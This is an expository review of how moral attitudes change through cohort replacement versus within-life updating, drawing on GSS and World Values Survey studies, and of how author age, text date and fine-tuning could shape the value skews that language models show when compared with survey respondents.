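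Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, tried to weigh Tormos's point against the case for replacement. They compared two models of the answers to 56 World Values Survey questions in eight countries. The first used only the respondent's birth cohort, and the second also let each cohort's average rise or fall steadily over time. They then divided the variation the first model explains by the variation the second explains. A ratio of 1 would mean that letting cohorts change explains nothing more. For the justifiability of homosexuality, the ratio was about 0.67 in the United States, and in Sweden the two sources of change were roughly equal. They see this as compatible with Tormos's findings, and it is, but the ratio is somewhat biased towards replacement, since a wide gap between cohorts raises it even when every cohort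 is changing fast.

The same study found that replacement matters more for topics that people find hard to discuss, such as abortion, euthanasia and suicide. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey asked 802 people in the eight countries to rate how hard most of their compatriots would find each question to discuss. The relationship was modest but had the same direction in every country. Replacement may matter more for these topics because people hold such views more deeply or seldom hear anyone else's. Views on institutions and on raising children changed more within cohorts.

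Davis's "tree ring" hypothesis is a narrower version of the idea that youth has a lasting effect on people's values. To test it, he projected the long-term trend across cohorts on 28 GSS attitude questions and looked for departures from it. Americans who turned 16 in the 1960s were more liberal than projected. The identification problem applies only to linear trends, so it does not undermine this finding.

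### Half a century of American attitudes

*America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends* (Hout, 2022) provides the broadest measurements, covering 283 GSS variables between 1972 and 2018. Hout estimated how strongly answers varied with birth cohort in a given survey year, and with survey year within a given cohort. Cohort had the stronger relationship for 195 variables, or 69%. The figures below are partial correlations, where 0 means no relationship.

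| Topic | Birth cohort | Survey year |
|---|---|---|
| Free speech for an atheist | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Whether premarital sex is wrong | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Gay marriage | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Whether same-sex relations are wrong | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Legalising marijuana | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Confidence in the press | 0.04 | 0.22 |

Attitudes to premarital sex are a clear case of change through replacement. In the early 1970s, 62% of Americans born before 1915 thought it was always wrong, while 51% of those born in 1954 thought it was not wrong at all. Hout found no significant change within cohorts over the following decades, and no significant difference between people born in 1954 and those born later. National attitudes therefore kept liberalising mainly because the older cohorts were dying.

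Views of same-sex relations changed both through the replacement of generations and within people's lives. Cohorts born around 1990 were far more accepting than those born around 1906. Within a given cohort, Americans became somewhat more disapproving in the 1970s and 1980s, but they were 30 percentage points more likely in 2018 than in 1990 to say that same-sex relations were "not wrong at all". Support for legal marijuana fell in every cohort during the 1980s, and overall support then rose from 17% of adults in 1987 to 67% in 2018. Replacement alone could hardly explain that reversal, especially since people born after the 1950s differed little from the 1954 cohort in any given year.

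In GSS panels, religious activities such as churchgoing are among the things that adults most often change permanently. Replacement could still be the main source of a national decline in attendance, because people who start attending can offset people who stop. But somebody's churchgoing at 25 is a weaker guide to their later churchgoing than their opinion of premarital sex at 25 is to their later opinion.

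An attitude can also change mainly within lives in one period and mainly through replacement in another. In *Communism, Conformity, Cohorts, and Categories*, Davis compared Americans' tolerance of communists and atheists in 1954 and 1972–73. Tolerant answers rose by about 23 percentage points. Replacement accounted for about 5 of these points and the better schooling of later cohorts for another 4, so most of the rise had other causes. Over the next half-century, however, support for an atheist's free speech changed almost entirely through cohort replacement.

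Younger cohorts are more liberal on most questions, but not all. Hout classed an answer as liberal if people who call themselves liberal give it more often. By that standard, the most recent cohorts were more liberal than the oldest on 62% of opinion questions and more conservative on 5%. The rest showed no trend or had no political lean. Millennials were slightly less willing than earlier cohorts to defend a racist's right to speak. For decades, each cohort held more feminist views on the role of women than the last, but cohorts born from 1967 on differ little from each other. Abortion attitudes changed less than most, ranking 237th of the 283 variables for total change. The share of people calling extramarital sex always wrong rose from 69% in 1976 to 84% in 2018.

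### Do adults change their minds for good?

Repeated surveys show how a cohort's average changes, but not how its individual members change. If half a cohort becomes more religious and the other half less, the average may stay the same, but a panel study, which surveys the same people each time, can detect the changes.

Kiley and Vaisey's *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020) used GSS panels from 2006 to 2014, in which each person was interviewed three times, about two years apart. It compared two models of how people answer. In the active updating model, something changes a person's view, and the new view becomes the starting point for the next answer. In the settled dispositions model, people have a fixed tendency, and their answers vary around it for reasons such as the week's news or a misread question.

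The two models make different predictions about the third interview. If people update, the second answer should be a better guide to the third than the first answer is. If people are settled, the first two answers should be equally good guides. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimated

expected third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

where β shows how predictable people's answers are overall and φ shows how much of the weight falls on the second answer. A φ of 0.5 points to settled dispositions, and a φ closer to 1 points to lasting change.

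One example is a question on whether abortion should be legal after rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If these changes were all noise, we would expect about half of the 257, or 129 people, to repeat the new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. The excess of 18 is less than 1% of the sample, even though people updated more on this question than on three quarters of the others.

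Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of updating on 75 of the 183 items, about 40%. The other 108 showed some updating, but usually not much, with most values of φ between 0.5 and 0.6. Only about one item in five gave them confidence that more than 2% of people had changed lastingly, and the figure did not exceed 5% on any item.

All six questions about gay rights showed updating, in years when Barack Obama and other party leaders came out in favour of gay marriage. People also made lasting changes in things that other people or objects help to maintain, such as party membership, going to bars and owning a gun. Confidence in the executive branch had the highest φ, but largely because the subject of the question changed when a new president took office between two of the interviews.

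Age made a consistent difference to updating on 22 of the 108 items. People aged 30 or under updated more on most of these. On political ideology, trust in other people and whether doctors should let terminal patients die, people over 30 showed no sign of updating. Older people updated more on eight items, including whether ageing parents should live with their children, which many people have little reason to consider when young.

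Vaisey and Omar Lizardo had reached a similar view in 2016, using repeated surveys rather than a panel. They asked whether the current year or a person's year of birth better predicts that person's attitudes. According to Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey's summary, most beliefs stayed fairly stable within cohorts.

Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge that their test misses a shift in which everybody moves in the same direction by the same amount, because it changes only the constant α, not φ. This matters for marijuana legalisation, where they found only weak updating and concluded that the recent change came mainly from replacement. But Hout's figures show large movements within cohorts over a longer time. Errors in recording answers also push φ towards 0.5, which makes people look more settled than they are.

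In a follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) analysed the three GSS panels separately, using all three of each person's answers. Across 536 combinations of question and panel, a model in which people's views are settled did better in 71% of cases and one in which people update their views did better in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. A stricter model, in which people don't update and the average doesn't move either, fitted 83% of cases acceptably. But each panel lasts only four years, which may be too short to detect a slow trend that would transform a country over forty.

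Researchers with longer panels have put more weight on adult life. Philipp Lersch's *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six long-running panels and argues that personal culture is imprinted early but can still change, for example after major transitions. Researchers disagree partly because some ask whether people change at all instead of how much. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* measured how much people changed on 609 items from seven surveys in five countries. Individual change was common but generally small, and in the United States it was less common among college graduates.

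Kiley (2021), in *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, found that attitudes that are stable on average over the long term often waver a great deal in the short term. Someone who gives different answers in March and June may still have the same tendency ten years later.

### What an age gap in one survey can tell us

A large gap between young and old on a moral question in a survey is more likely to reflect lasting differences between cohorts than youthful views that people will outgrow, at least for American attitudes to gender, race and sex. Few adults in the panels changed their views lastingly on these topics, apart from gay rights.

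However, the panels can't exclude a slow effect of ageing. In the version of the invented society where ageing lowers agreement by 0.4 points out of 100 a year, the effect is only 1.6 points during a four-year panel but 16 points between the ages of 20 and 60. Hout looked for age effects by testing whether cohorts followed differently shaped paths over time, and found significant differences for only 25 of the 283 variables. But this test would miss a steady effect of ageing, because it would shift all the paths alike.

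Better evidence comes from cohorts that researchers have followed for most of their adult lives. Americans born in 1954 were 18 at the first GSS and 64 in 2018, and their cohort's views on premarital sex barely changed. Ageing therefore probably had little effect on these views, unless a period effect cancelled it out. For a question without such a long record, even one old survey helps. If the young of 1980 differed from their elders as much as the young do now, and the national average has not changed since, people have probably been dropping the view as they age.

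The direction of the difference between today's young people and their elders is safer to predict than the views the young will hold later. On same-sex relations, younger American cohorts remained more accepting than older ones while the views of all cohorts changed considerably. Fosse cites Ryder's complaint that comparisons made at a single date foster "the illusion of immutable structure", and a forecast that assumes today's answers will persist has the same fault.

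The British figures on casual sex need especially careful reading, because Baby Boomers became much more accepting after 2009, when they were well past the age at which Mannheim and Ryder expected people's views to settle. The members of Gen Z who answered in 2022 were all under 30, the age by which Kiley and Vaisey found some views hardening. Gen Z will probably remain more permissive than the Pre-War generation ever was, but its acceptance of casual sex may still rise or fall considerably.

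## Separating author age, text date and fine-tuning in a language model

Unlike a survey respondent, who has one age and one year of birth, a language model learns from text that people of many ages wrote in many years, so its answer to a survey question mixes their views. To find out where a value skew comes from, researchers can sort the training text into cells by the author's age group and the span of years in which the text was written. For example, one cell would hold everything that people in their twenties wrote between 2015 and 2020.

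### A model's answer as a weighted average

Each cell implies an answer to a value question, roughly the average of the views in its text. As a first approximation,

base model's answer = sum of (cell weight × cell answer) + error

finished model's answer = base model's answer + fine-tuning shift

The weights add up to 1, and the simplest choice for a cell's weight is its share of the pretraining corpus.

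The way base models learn gives some reason to expect averaging. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe a base model as a mixture of the people who wrote its training text. They write the probability of a reply u in a context c as

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

where z is the state of the speaker, including beliefs, emotions and goals. For each kind of speaker who might be talking in this context, we multiply the probability of that speaker by the probability that they would give this reply, and then add up the results. Pretraining moves the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the corpus, so with enough text and training the model should approach this mixture. Grouping the speakers by age and date of writing, and averaging their numerical answers, gives the formula for the base model.

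The term p(z | c) makes a cell's weight depend on the context. A speaker is more likely to be young on a gaming forum than in a parish newsletter. Text on subjects unrelated to the context should also carry little weight. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from four pretraining datasets, leaving out code and mathematics. On average, they classified only 5.4% of the documents as left-leaning or right-leaning. For a political question, the ages of the people who wrote that small fraction probably matter more than the ages of everyone else in the corpus.

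### A worked example

Another moral statement in the invented society follows the same trends as before (0.4 points lower per year of age, 0.6 points higher per calendar year). To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that everyone is either 25 or 65 and that people's writing implies the same answers they would give in a survey.

| Cell | Answer | Share of corpus | Answer × share |
|---|---|---|---|
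| Age 25, written in 2000 | 50 | 10% | 5.0 |
| Age 65, written in 2000 | 34 | 10% | 3.4 |
| Age 25, written in 2020 | 62 | 60% | 37.2 |
| Age 65, written in 2020 | 46 | 20% | 9.2 |
| Base model | | 100% | 54.8 |

Half of the public of 2020 is 25 and half is 65, so the public averages 54. The base model has a value skew of only 0.8 points, but two larger skews nearly cancel:

- **Author age: +3.2.** The 25-year-olds wrote 70% of the corpus and make up 50% of the public. Their answers are 16 points higher than those of the 65-year-olds, and 0.2 × 16 = 3.2.
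- **Old text: −2.4.** A fifth of the corpus dates from 2000, when both age groups scored 12 points lower than in 2020, and 0.2 × 12 = 2.4.

Deleting the old text to bring the model up to date would make it less representative. Twenty-five-year-olds would have written three quarters of the remaining text, and the base model's answer would rise to 58, or 4 points above the public's.

The answer alone can't reveal any of this. A corpus written entirely in 2020, with 55% of it by 25-year-olds, would also produce 54.8.

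Now suppose the finished model's answer is 60. The total skew is then 6 points, of which pretraining as a whole contributed 0.8 and fine-tuning 5.2. A researcher who tests only the finished model may well mistakenly blame young authors, because 60 is close to the 25-year-olds' answer of 62.

The example is simpler than real data in two ways. First, the gap between the age groups is 16 points in both years. If it had widened over time, how much of the skew is attributed to author age and how much to old text could depend on which one the researcher calculated first. Second, the authors are typical of their age groups, which is unlikely in practice. People who argue about morality online at 65 may differ a good deal from other 65-year-olds, and giving their text more weight would not fix that.

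### Causes a developer can test and causes nobody can

A developer can test which cells or training stages cause a skew. They can pretrain a second model on text with fewer young authors, or repeat the fine-tuning with different raters, and measure how much the answer changes. Demographers can't run comparable experiments, which is why Fosse and Winship call age, period and cohort "causally ill-defined."

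These experiments can't explain why the 25-year-olds of 2020 score 62, because the identification problem applies to cells as well as to survey answers. All accounts on the solution line imply the same answers for each cell, so they also predict the same result for any reweighting of the corpus. Researchers could tell the accounts apart only with something like writing by people who were 20 in 1950 but not born around 1930, which can't exist.

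Developers can remove today's skew without addressing this problem, because the answers from each cell are enough to calculate the right weights. But unless every trend continues, they have to address it to know whether the model will still match the public in 2040.

### How well does averaging describe a base model?

Kang and colleagues had base models write the next human message in Reddit conversations and in two collections of chats between people and AI systems, then compared the results with what people had written. On a scale where 1 means the two sets are statistically indistinguishable, the larger base models scored 0.95 to 0.97. Fine-tuned versions scored well below that. These results support the idea of a mixture, but the study didn't test whether each age group's weight matches its share of the text.

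Ceron and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.88, across eight policy issues, between the stances in training text and those of the models trained on it. The correlation was already 0.92 between the base version of OLMo 3, an open model, and its main pretraining dataset. However, a model that doubled every lean in its training text would show the same correlation as one that reproduced each lean exactly. The result therefore supports the direction of the formula but provides little evidence about its weights.

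The formula counts a document that appears ten times as ten documents, and it gives a cell with 1% of the text 1% of the influence. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that a source's influence can fall far below its share of the text. They mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and tested which facts the models could recall. When biographies made up 20% of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers) recalled almost nothing, even after about 3,000 passes over each biography. Recall began to climb steadily only above 30%, though this threshold is lower for larger models. The researchers attribute the effect to limited capacity, which a model uses where it reduces prediction errors most, so it may not learn a small source.

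Thresholds are probably lower for values than for biographies, because a moral outlook shows up in many documents, while each person's birthplace has to be memorised separately. Still, a small cell could have less influence than its share of the data suggests, and an experiment on a small model could miss an effect that a large model would show.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports experiments that trained small models on contradictory text. The probability a model gave each version depended on how predictable that version was, and training did not filter out a false rule that was consistent. If values work similarly, an age group that repeats a view in much the same way may influence a model more than an equally large group that argues about it.

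Developers also change the weights on purpose. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) tested a quality filter used in Google's PaLM and GLaM models. The filter scores web pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites, and its strictest setting removed more than half of the corpus. Such a filter would favour whichever ages write in that style. The formula can account for this if researchers count the shares after filtering, but the effects can be surprising. The filter rated books as high-quality text, yet using it on web pages made models worse at answering questions about books.

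A historian who quotes a Victorian sermon in 2020 adds Victorian views to a 2020 cell. Suppose that a tenth of what the 25-year-olds wrote in 2020 quotes people whose views would score 20. The cell's answer falls from 62 to 57.8 and the base model's from 54.8 to about 52.3, so the skew changes from +0.8 to −1.7 although no author has changed their mind. The true effect could be smaller, because p(z | c) depends on context. A model may learn to produce Victorian opinions after "a clergyman wrote in 1890" and seldom anywhere else.

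For the same reason, removing a group's text doesn't remove everything a model can learn about that group. When Longpre and colleagues removed academic sources from a corpus, models did slightly better on academic questions. Removing a large general web crawl made models clearly worse on those questions, probably because the crawl also covered many academic topics. A corpus with no authors over 60 would still contain many younger people's accounts, some of them negative, of what their grandparents think.

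### The persona of the finished model

Chatbots keep a fairly constant character across their answers. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. It describes the view that fine-tuning builds the assistant's persona from fragments of many speakers. Kang and colleagues argue that after fine-tuning, the personality part of z hardly depends on the context. On that view, fine-tuning both shifts the average and changes which speakers contribute to it.

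*Story Imprinting* (2026) provides evidence that characters with equal shares of the fine-tuning text can influence a model unequally. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on 8,000 short stories, half with a helpful character and half with a dismissive one. When told not to do something, one type of character began talking about bees and the other about crows, and the researchers swapped the animals in a second version. In ordinary chats afterwards, the model showed the helpful character's quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%.

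The similarity can be less obvious than helpfulness. In another experiment in *Story Imprinting*, the stories differed only in the university named on a character's mug or sweatshirt. The model showed the quirks of characters from elite universities in 49.6% of conversations and those of other characters in 21.7%. Moral views also transferred. When the characters from elite universities argued for prioritizing future generations, about 55% of the model's free-form answers did too, compared with about 28% when the researchers assigned universities at random.

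Researchers could run the same experiment with age by writing stories that are identical except that the helper is 25 in some and 65 in others. If the assistant learned more from the younger helpers, young people's text could have extra influence even in a corpus perfectly balanced by age. The result would also be relevant to quotation, because the stories vary the character's age and not the author's.

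### Fine-tuning is not a fixed shift

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the mix of opinions in fine-tuning data. They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans had different majority answers, and built datasets in which one group's answers made up from 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10 percentage points. The groups differed by party, education or religion, not by age. On questions that the training data covered, the models sided with the group that supplied most of the examples more often than its share of the examples would predict. When the models reasoned before answering, the results were close to proportional.

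The effect of fine-tuning also depended on what a model had already learned, so the same data can shift different models differently. In models that had learned to favour one party's answers, a second round of imitation training on balanced examples removed the preference. Balanced training with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies without a reward model, left most of it in place.

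In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found that imitation training had the most influence on a model's values. After training on real chatbot conversations, one base model became much more neutral on immigration, and the probability of a neutral reply rose by 0.38. When the same base model was trained on machine-written instructions instead, it hardly became more neutral but supported immigration more often. Later training on standard sets of preferred and rejected replies changed little, because both replies in a pair usually expressed similar values. With such pairs, replacing young raters with old ones can't change the model's values much, even if the two groups hold different beliefs.

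Pretraining can also influence how a model judges answers. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from different base models on identical preference data. Those built on Meta's Llama favoured words about agency, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about communion with others. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) found that the subject of the fine-tuning data matters too. Training on helpfulness weakened the compassion for animals that a model had learned earlier, while training on coding preserved it.

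Some fine-tuning text is written by other models, so it has no author age. Liu, Xu and colleagues had models with known political or religious leanings answer general test questions, including school mathematics problems, and fine-tuned smaller models on the answers. The smaller models moved towards the opinions of the models that wrote the answers, although the training text contained no explicit opinion questions. A table that sorts text by author age therefore needs an extra row for text written by other models.

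### Tracing an answer to its sources

Retraining a large model for every question about its data takes a lot of computation, so researchers try to estimate the result instead. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) describes influence functions, a common tool, as a first-order approximation to full retraining. They estimate how an answer would change if one training example counted slightly more or less, then extrapolate linearly. Adding up the estimates for all documents by young authors would roughly estimate those documents' combined contribution. The linear extrapolation is likely to be inaccurate for large changes, especially near a threshold like the one Gu and colleagues found.

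A resemblance between an answer and a document is weak evidence that the document influenced the answer. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which studied models for tabular data, distinguishes a match with the data's source from a measured effect under retraining and from a stable attribution. A chatbot's answer may read like a 25-year-old's blog post and stay the same after the developer removes every such post from the training data and retrains the model.

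### Comparisons that would isolate each source

The last column below applies the formula to the worked example.

| Source | Change | Keep the same | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author age | Young authors' share, from 70% to 50% | Dates, websites, topics, amount of text | Base answer falls from 54.8 to 51.6 |
| Text date | Replace text from 2000 with text from 2020 | Author ages, websites, topics, amount of text | Base answer rises from 54.8 to 57.2 |
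| All fine-tuning | Test the model before and after | Base model, questions | Answer rises from 54.8 to 60 |
| Raters | Raters' ages | Base model, replies to compare, instructions | Some part of the 5.2 |
| Written principles | The principles | Base model, raters, other training data | Some part of the 5.2 |
| Survey date | Compare with the public of 2000 | The finished model | Skew rises from 6 to 18 |

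Matching the websites and topics is the hard part of the author-age comparison. If young authors write mostly on forums and old ones mostly in newspapers, changing each group's share of the text also changes the balance of forum and newspaper writing. The experiment then measures the combined effect of age and source, which may be all a developer needs to know when choosing text, but it doesn't isolate the effect of age.

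Researchers should also fine-tune each of two base models with each of two groups of raters, giving four finished models. If changing the raters moves both base models by the same amount, the raters' effect can fairly be described as a fixed shift; otherwise, no single number describes it. Training models of more than one size on text with several different shares of young authors would reveal any thresholds. Removing quotations from otherwise identical training text would measure their effect, and asking a base model the same question first in the style of a forum and then of a newspaper would show how much the weights depend on context.

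Experiments on this scale are feasible. Longpre and colleagues pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the collection date, the filters and the sources. A study of values would need to use the date of writing instead of the collection date. OLMo 3 is probably the easiest place to start for fine-tuning, because it is the only one of the three model families in Ceron and colleagues' study with complete pretraining and fine-tuning data available.

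## Survey comparisons: which age groups and years models answer like

Most studies of value skew give a population survey to an existing model, without retraining it, and look for the respondents whose answers are closest to the model's. Such studies have found that models answer like young people and like people interviewed recently. But a close match has several possible causes, some unrelated to the age of anyone involved in training.

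### The lean towards the young

In *The Generation Gap*, Liu and colleagues compared six models with people in 62 countries. The models were OpenAI's ChatGPT and InstructGPT and the openly available Mistral, Vicuna, FLAN-T5 and FLAN-UL2. All six are long out of date, so the results describe an early generation of chatbots.

The researchers sorted the questions of the World Values Survey into 13 categories, such as religious values, ethical values and perceptions of migration. In each category they had a list of average answers for every age group in every country, and another list for the model. They condensed each list into three numbers with principal component analysis, a technique that combines questions people tend to answer in related ways. The three numbers work as coordinates, so the researchers could measure the distance from the model to each age group and rank a country's six groups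 from 1 (nearest) to 6 (farthest). They then fitted a straight line to the ranks:

rank = β + α × age group

The age groups are numbered from 1 (18–24) to 6 (65 and over). The slope α is 1 if the distance grows with every step up in age and −1 if it shrinks with every step, so a positive slope means the model leans towards the young.

In the United States, the slopes generally showed that the models were closer to younger people. The same was true in China for most categories, with a few exceptions such as happiness and well-being. This tendency was less evident in Ethiopia and Nigeria, and Liu and colleagues left explaining why to later work.

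Six models and 13 categories give 78 slopes, of which 46 differed from zero in either direction at the 10% significance level. Chance alone would produce about eight if the ranks came in random order. In 18 cases the distance rose or fell with every step in age, which would happen about once in 360 tries if the order were random. The significance test makes the lean look better established than it is, because random order is the wrong comparison. People of 30 answer much like people of 40, so the six groups tend to lie along a path, and the distances from almost any point beyond either end of that path will rise or fall steadily.

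Ranks also discard the size of the differences. A model whose distances from the six age groups, youngest to oldest, are 5.00, 5.01, 5.02 and so on gets the same slope as one whose distances are 0, 1, 2 and so on, although only the second model answers like the young.

### Base models and their fine-tuned versions

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models' answers to 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls of 2017 to 2021 with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The models, from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, included both base and fine-tuned ones, which gives a clue to when in training a skew arises.

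Instead of collecting single answers, they recorded the probability that the model gave to each option and compared this distribution with the spread of answers in each group:

similarity = 1 − distance ÷ (number of options − 1), averaged over the questions

The distance is the average number of steps along the answer scale that people would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. A similarity of 1 is a perfect match. These are the scores for the youngest and oldest groups:

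| Model | Stage | Ages 18–29 | Ages 65+ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| j1-grande (AI21) | Base | 0.815 | 0.791 | 0.024 |
| j1-jumbo (AI21) | Base | 0.818 | 0.792 | 0.026 |
| ada (OpenAI) | Base | 0.828 | 0.800 | 0.028 |
| davinci (OpenAI) | Base | 0.795 | 0.770 | 0.025 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta (AI21) | Fine-tuned | 0.808 | 0.779 | 0.029 |
| text-ada-001 (OpenAI) | Fine-tuned | 0.704 | 0.704 | 0.000 |
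| text-davinci-001 (OpenAI) | Fine-tuned | 0.714 | 0.707 | 0.007 |
| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | Fine-tuned | 0.764 | 0.752 | 0.012 |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | Fine-tuned | 0.700 | 0.698 | 0.002 |

Every base model was closer to people under 30 than to people over 65. Raters can't explain this, except possibly for j1-grande, which Santurkar and colleagues think AI21 may have fine-tuned without disclosing it. Newer text probably doesn't explain it either, at least for ada and davinci. OpenAI described both models in 2020, so their training text was at most about three years newer than the oldest polls, and it was older than the latest ones. The obvious remaining explanation is the age of the people who wrote the training text.

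The difference is small, however. On a question with four options, 0.025 corresponds to moving seven or eight people in every hundred by one option. The difference may also arise because the base models often seem to spread their probability over the options without much regard to their content. Ada, by far the smallest base model, scored higher than all the other models for every age group. The base models also gave a probability of 13% to 21% to refusing to answer, which only 1.5% of people chose. Picking at random among five options would produce a refusal 20% of the time. A model that spreads its probability this way will be closest to whichever group is most evenly divided among the options. If young Americans are more evenly divided than old Americans, the model will match the young better, regardless of who wrote its training text. Researchers could check this by scoring a fake model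 that gives every option the same probability. If it also came out closer to the young, the base models' lean would be weak evidence about whose views their training text reflects.

OpenAI's fine-tuned models had much smaller age differences, mainly because they matched everyone worse. Santurkar and colleagues' claim that all the models represent people over 65 poorly is fair for the base models, but text-ada-001 matched the oldest group exactly as well as the youngest, and text-davinci-003 matched them almost equally well.

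The political gap widened. Davinci scored 0.772 for very conservative Americans and 0.768 for very liberal ones, while text-davinci-003 scored 0.661 and 0.711. The later fine-tuned OpenAI models were also closer to the rich than to the poor, whereas the base models were closer to the poor. So OpenAI's models became relatively more liberal during training while their lean towards the young shrank. This makes a model's liberal answers weak evidence that it answers like young people, even though young Americans are more liberal on average.

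### Closeness to recent surveys

Other researchers have examined which period's public opinion models most resemble. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared models' answers with survey responses to 75 opinion questions that appeared in the fifth, sixth and seventh waves of the World Values Survey, which ran from 2005 to 2022. OpenAI's GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 both answered most like respondents in the seventh wave. The researchers suggest that recent raters or the growth of social media text could be responsible, but they tested neither explanation.

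The choice of countries weakens the result. Liu, Kaneko and Chu kept only the countries that the model matched about as well as the average of all countries' answers did, within 0.02 on the similarity scale that Santurkar and colleagues used. Because models matched most countries worse than the average did, this mostly kept countries where the model did comparatively well. They also selected the countries using data from the seventh wave, which then came out closest to the models' answers.

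Selecting countries by their seventh-wave scores can create a false trend. Suppose a model's true similarity is 0.86 for every country in every wave, and random error moves each measured score up or down by 0.02. The countries with high seventh-wave scores will average 0.88 in that wave and 0.86 in the earlier ones, so the scores seem to rise towards the present although nothing has changed. The real selection rule was less direct, so the bias may be small, but it favours the reported finding. Choosing the countries by their fifth-wave scores, or keeping all of them, would remove the bias.

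The selection also left each model with its own short list of countries and regions. GPT-5's were Argentina, Uruguay, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. DeepSeek-R1's were Hong Kong, Japan, Australia, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United States.

The answers are also estimates of public opinion, because the prompt called for a percentage for each option based on the model's "understanding of how humans may respond". A chatbot could accurately estimate how many people disapprove of casual sex and still pick 8 out of 10 when a user wants a single answer from it. The seventh wave may be the easiest to estimate simply because a lot has been written about its results.

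### Younger or later?

A lean towards the young and a lean towards the present are hard to tell apart. In the worked example from the invented society, the finished model scored 60 in 2020, 6 points above the public. Since agreement there falls by 0.4 points per year of age and rises by 0.6 per calendar year, that answer matches a 30-year-old of 2020, who is 15 years younger than the average member of the public. It also matches the whole public of 2030, if the trends continue. Any combination that satisfies

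0.4 × years younger + 0.6 × years later = 6

fits the model's answer equally well, for example 7.5 years younger and 5 years later.

This affects both of the findings about real models. Liu and colleagues' American survey answers were six years older than the version of ChatGPT they tested. In the invented society, six years of change amount to 3.6 points, so a perfectly average model with up-to-date text would look nine years too young. In a comparison of survey waves, an age difference can instead be mistaken for a difference in date. A model trained only on text that 30-year-olds wrote in 2005 would match the general public of 2015, and a researcher who didn't look at age would conclude that its text was recent.

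Comparing the model with every age group in every wave doesn't help for a question like this one, because a score of 60 would match 30-year-olds in 2020, 45-year-olds in 2030 and 60-year-olds in 2040.

Different questions do help, because a gap between ages doesn't always come with a change over time. Suppose agreement with a second statement also falls by 0.4 points per year of age, but the public's average never moves. A model that is 6 points above the public on both statements must be answering like someone 15 years younger. If it is 6 points above on the first statement and level with the public on the second, it is answering like the public of ten years later. If it is 6 points above on the first and 3 points above on the second, the mixture of 7.5 years younger and 5 years later is correct.

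Real surveys contain questions of both kinds. Fare dodging in Britain resembles the second statement, because attitudes differ widely by age but the average has stayed flat over time. Training on text by young authors should make a model lenient about fare dodging, but recent text alone should not. Answers about American confidence in the press, which varies much more by year than by cohort, would reveal the text's date better than its authors' ages. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Liu, Kaneko and Chu made this comparison, since the former used one wave of the survey and the latter did not divide people by age.

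The calculation assumes that the model's answers match the same age and year on every topic. With dozens of questions, researchers could test this by measuring how far the answers fall from those predicted by the best-fitting age and year. If the differences are large, no single combination of age and year describes the model well.

Differences between countries further complicate the comparison. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared 840 answers to personal dilemmas from Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini with seventh-wave data from ten countries. The models gave more individualist advice than the surveyed public would favour, and the gap was largest in Nigeria, at more than twice the average. If young people in a country are more individualist than their elders, a model that has picked up American or western European attitudes will look young there. The large gap in Nigeria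 is compatible with the weak lean that Liu and colleagues found there with earlier models, because a model can be far from Nigerians of all ages without being noticeably nearer to the young ones.

Japan was the exception, where the models were less individualist than the public. The study attributes this to traditional stereotypes about Japanese culture. The same model could therefore seem ahead of public opinion in Nigeria and decades behind it in Japan. The individualist lean also varied with the subject of the dilemma. It was stronger on marriage and gender roles and reversed on authority at work.

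### Answers more extreme than any age group's

In the invented society of 2020, 25-year-olds average 62 and 65-year-olds average 46. A model that scores 95 is 33 points from the young and 49 from the old. Ranking by distance would classify it as young, even though it is far from both averages. A model that scores 5 would be classified as old because 46 is the nearer average. In general, a model that is more extreme than every age group will look young whenever the young are the group nearest that extreme.

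Liu and colleagues found some answers of this kind and replied that they were claiming a tendency towards the young, not a resemblance to them. That position is consistent but leaves open what the tendency means. If fine-tuning pushed a model towards the most tolerant answer on every question, and the young are usually more tolerant, the slopes would still show a tendency towards the young even if every author and rater had been over 65.

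Abortion may be one issue on which models answer more like younger people. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) gave four models parts of the World Values Survey and found that they accepted abortion more than the world average, and that their answers were far from those of most men and most women. In any country where acceptance declines with age, such answers would contribute to models matching younger people more closely than older ones.

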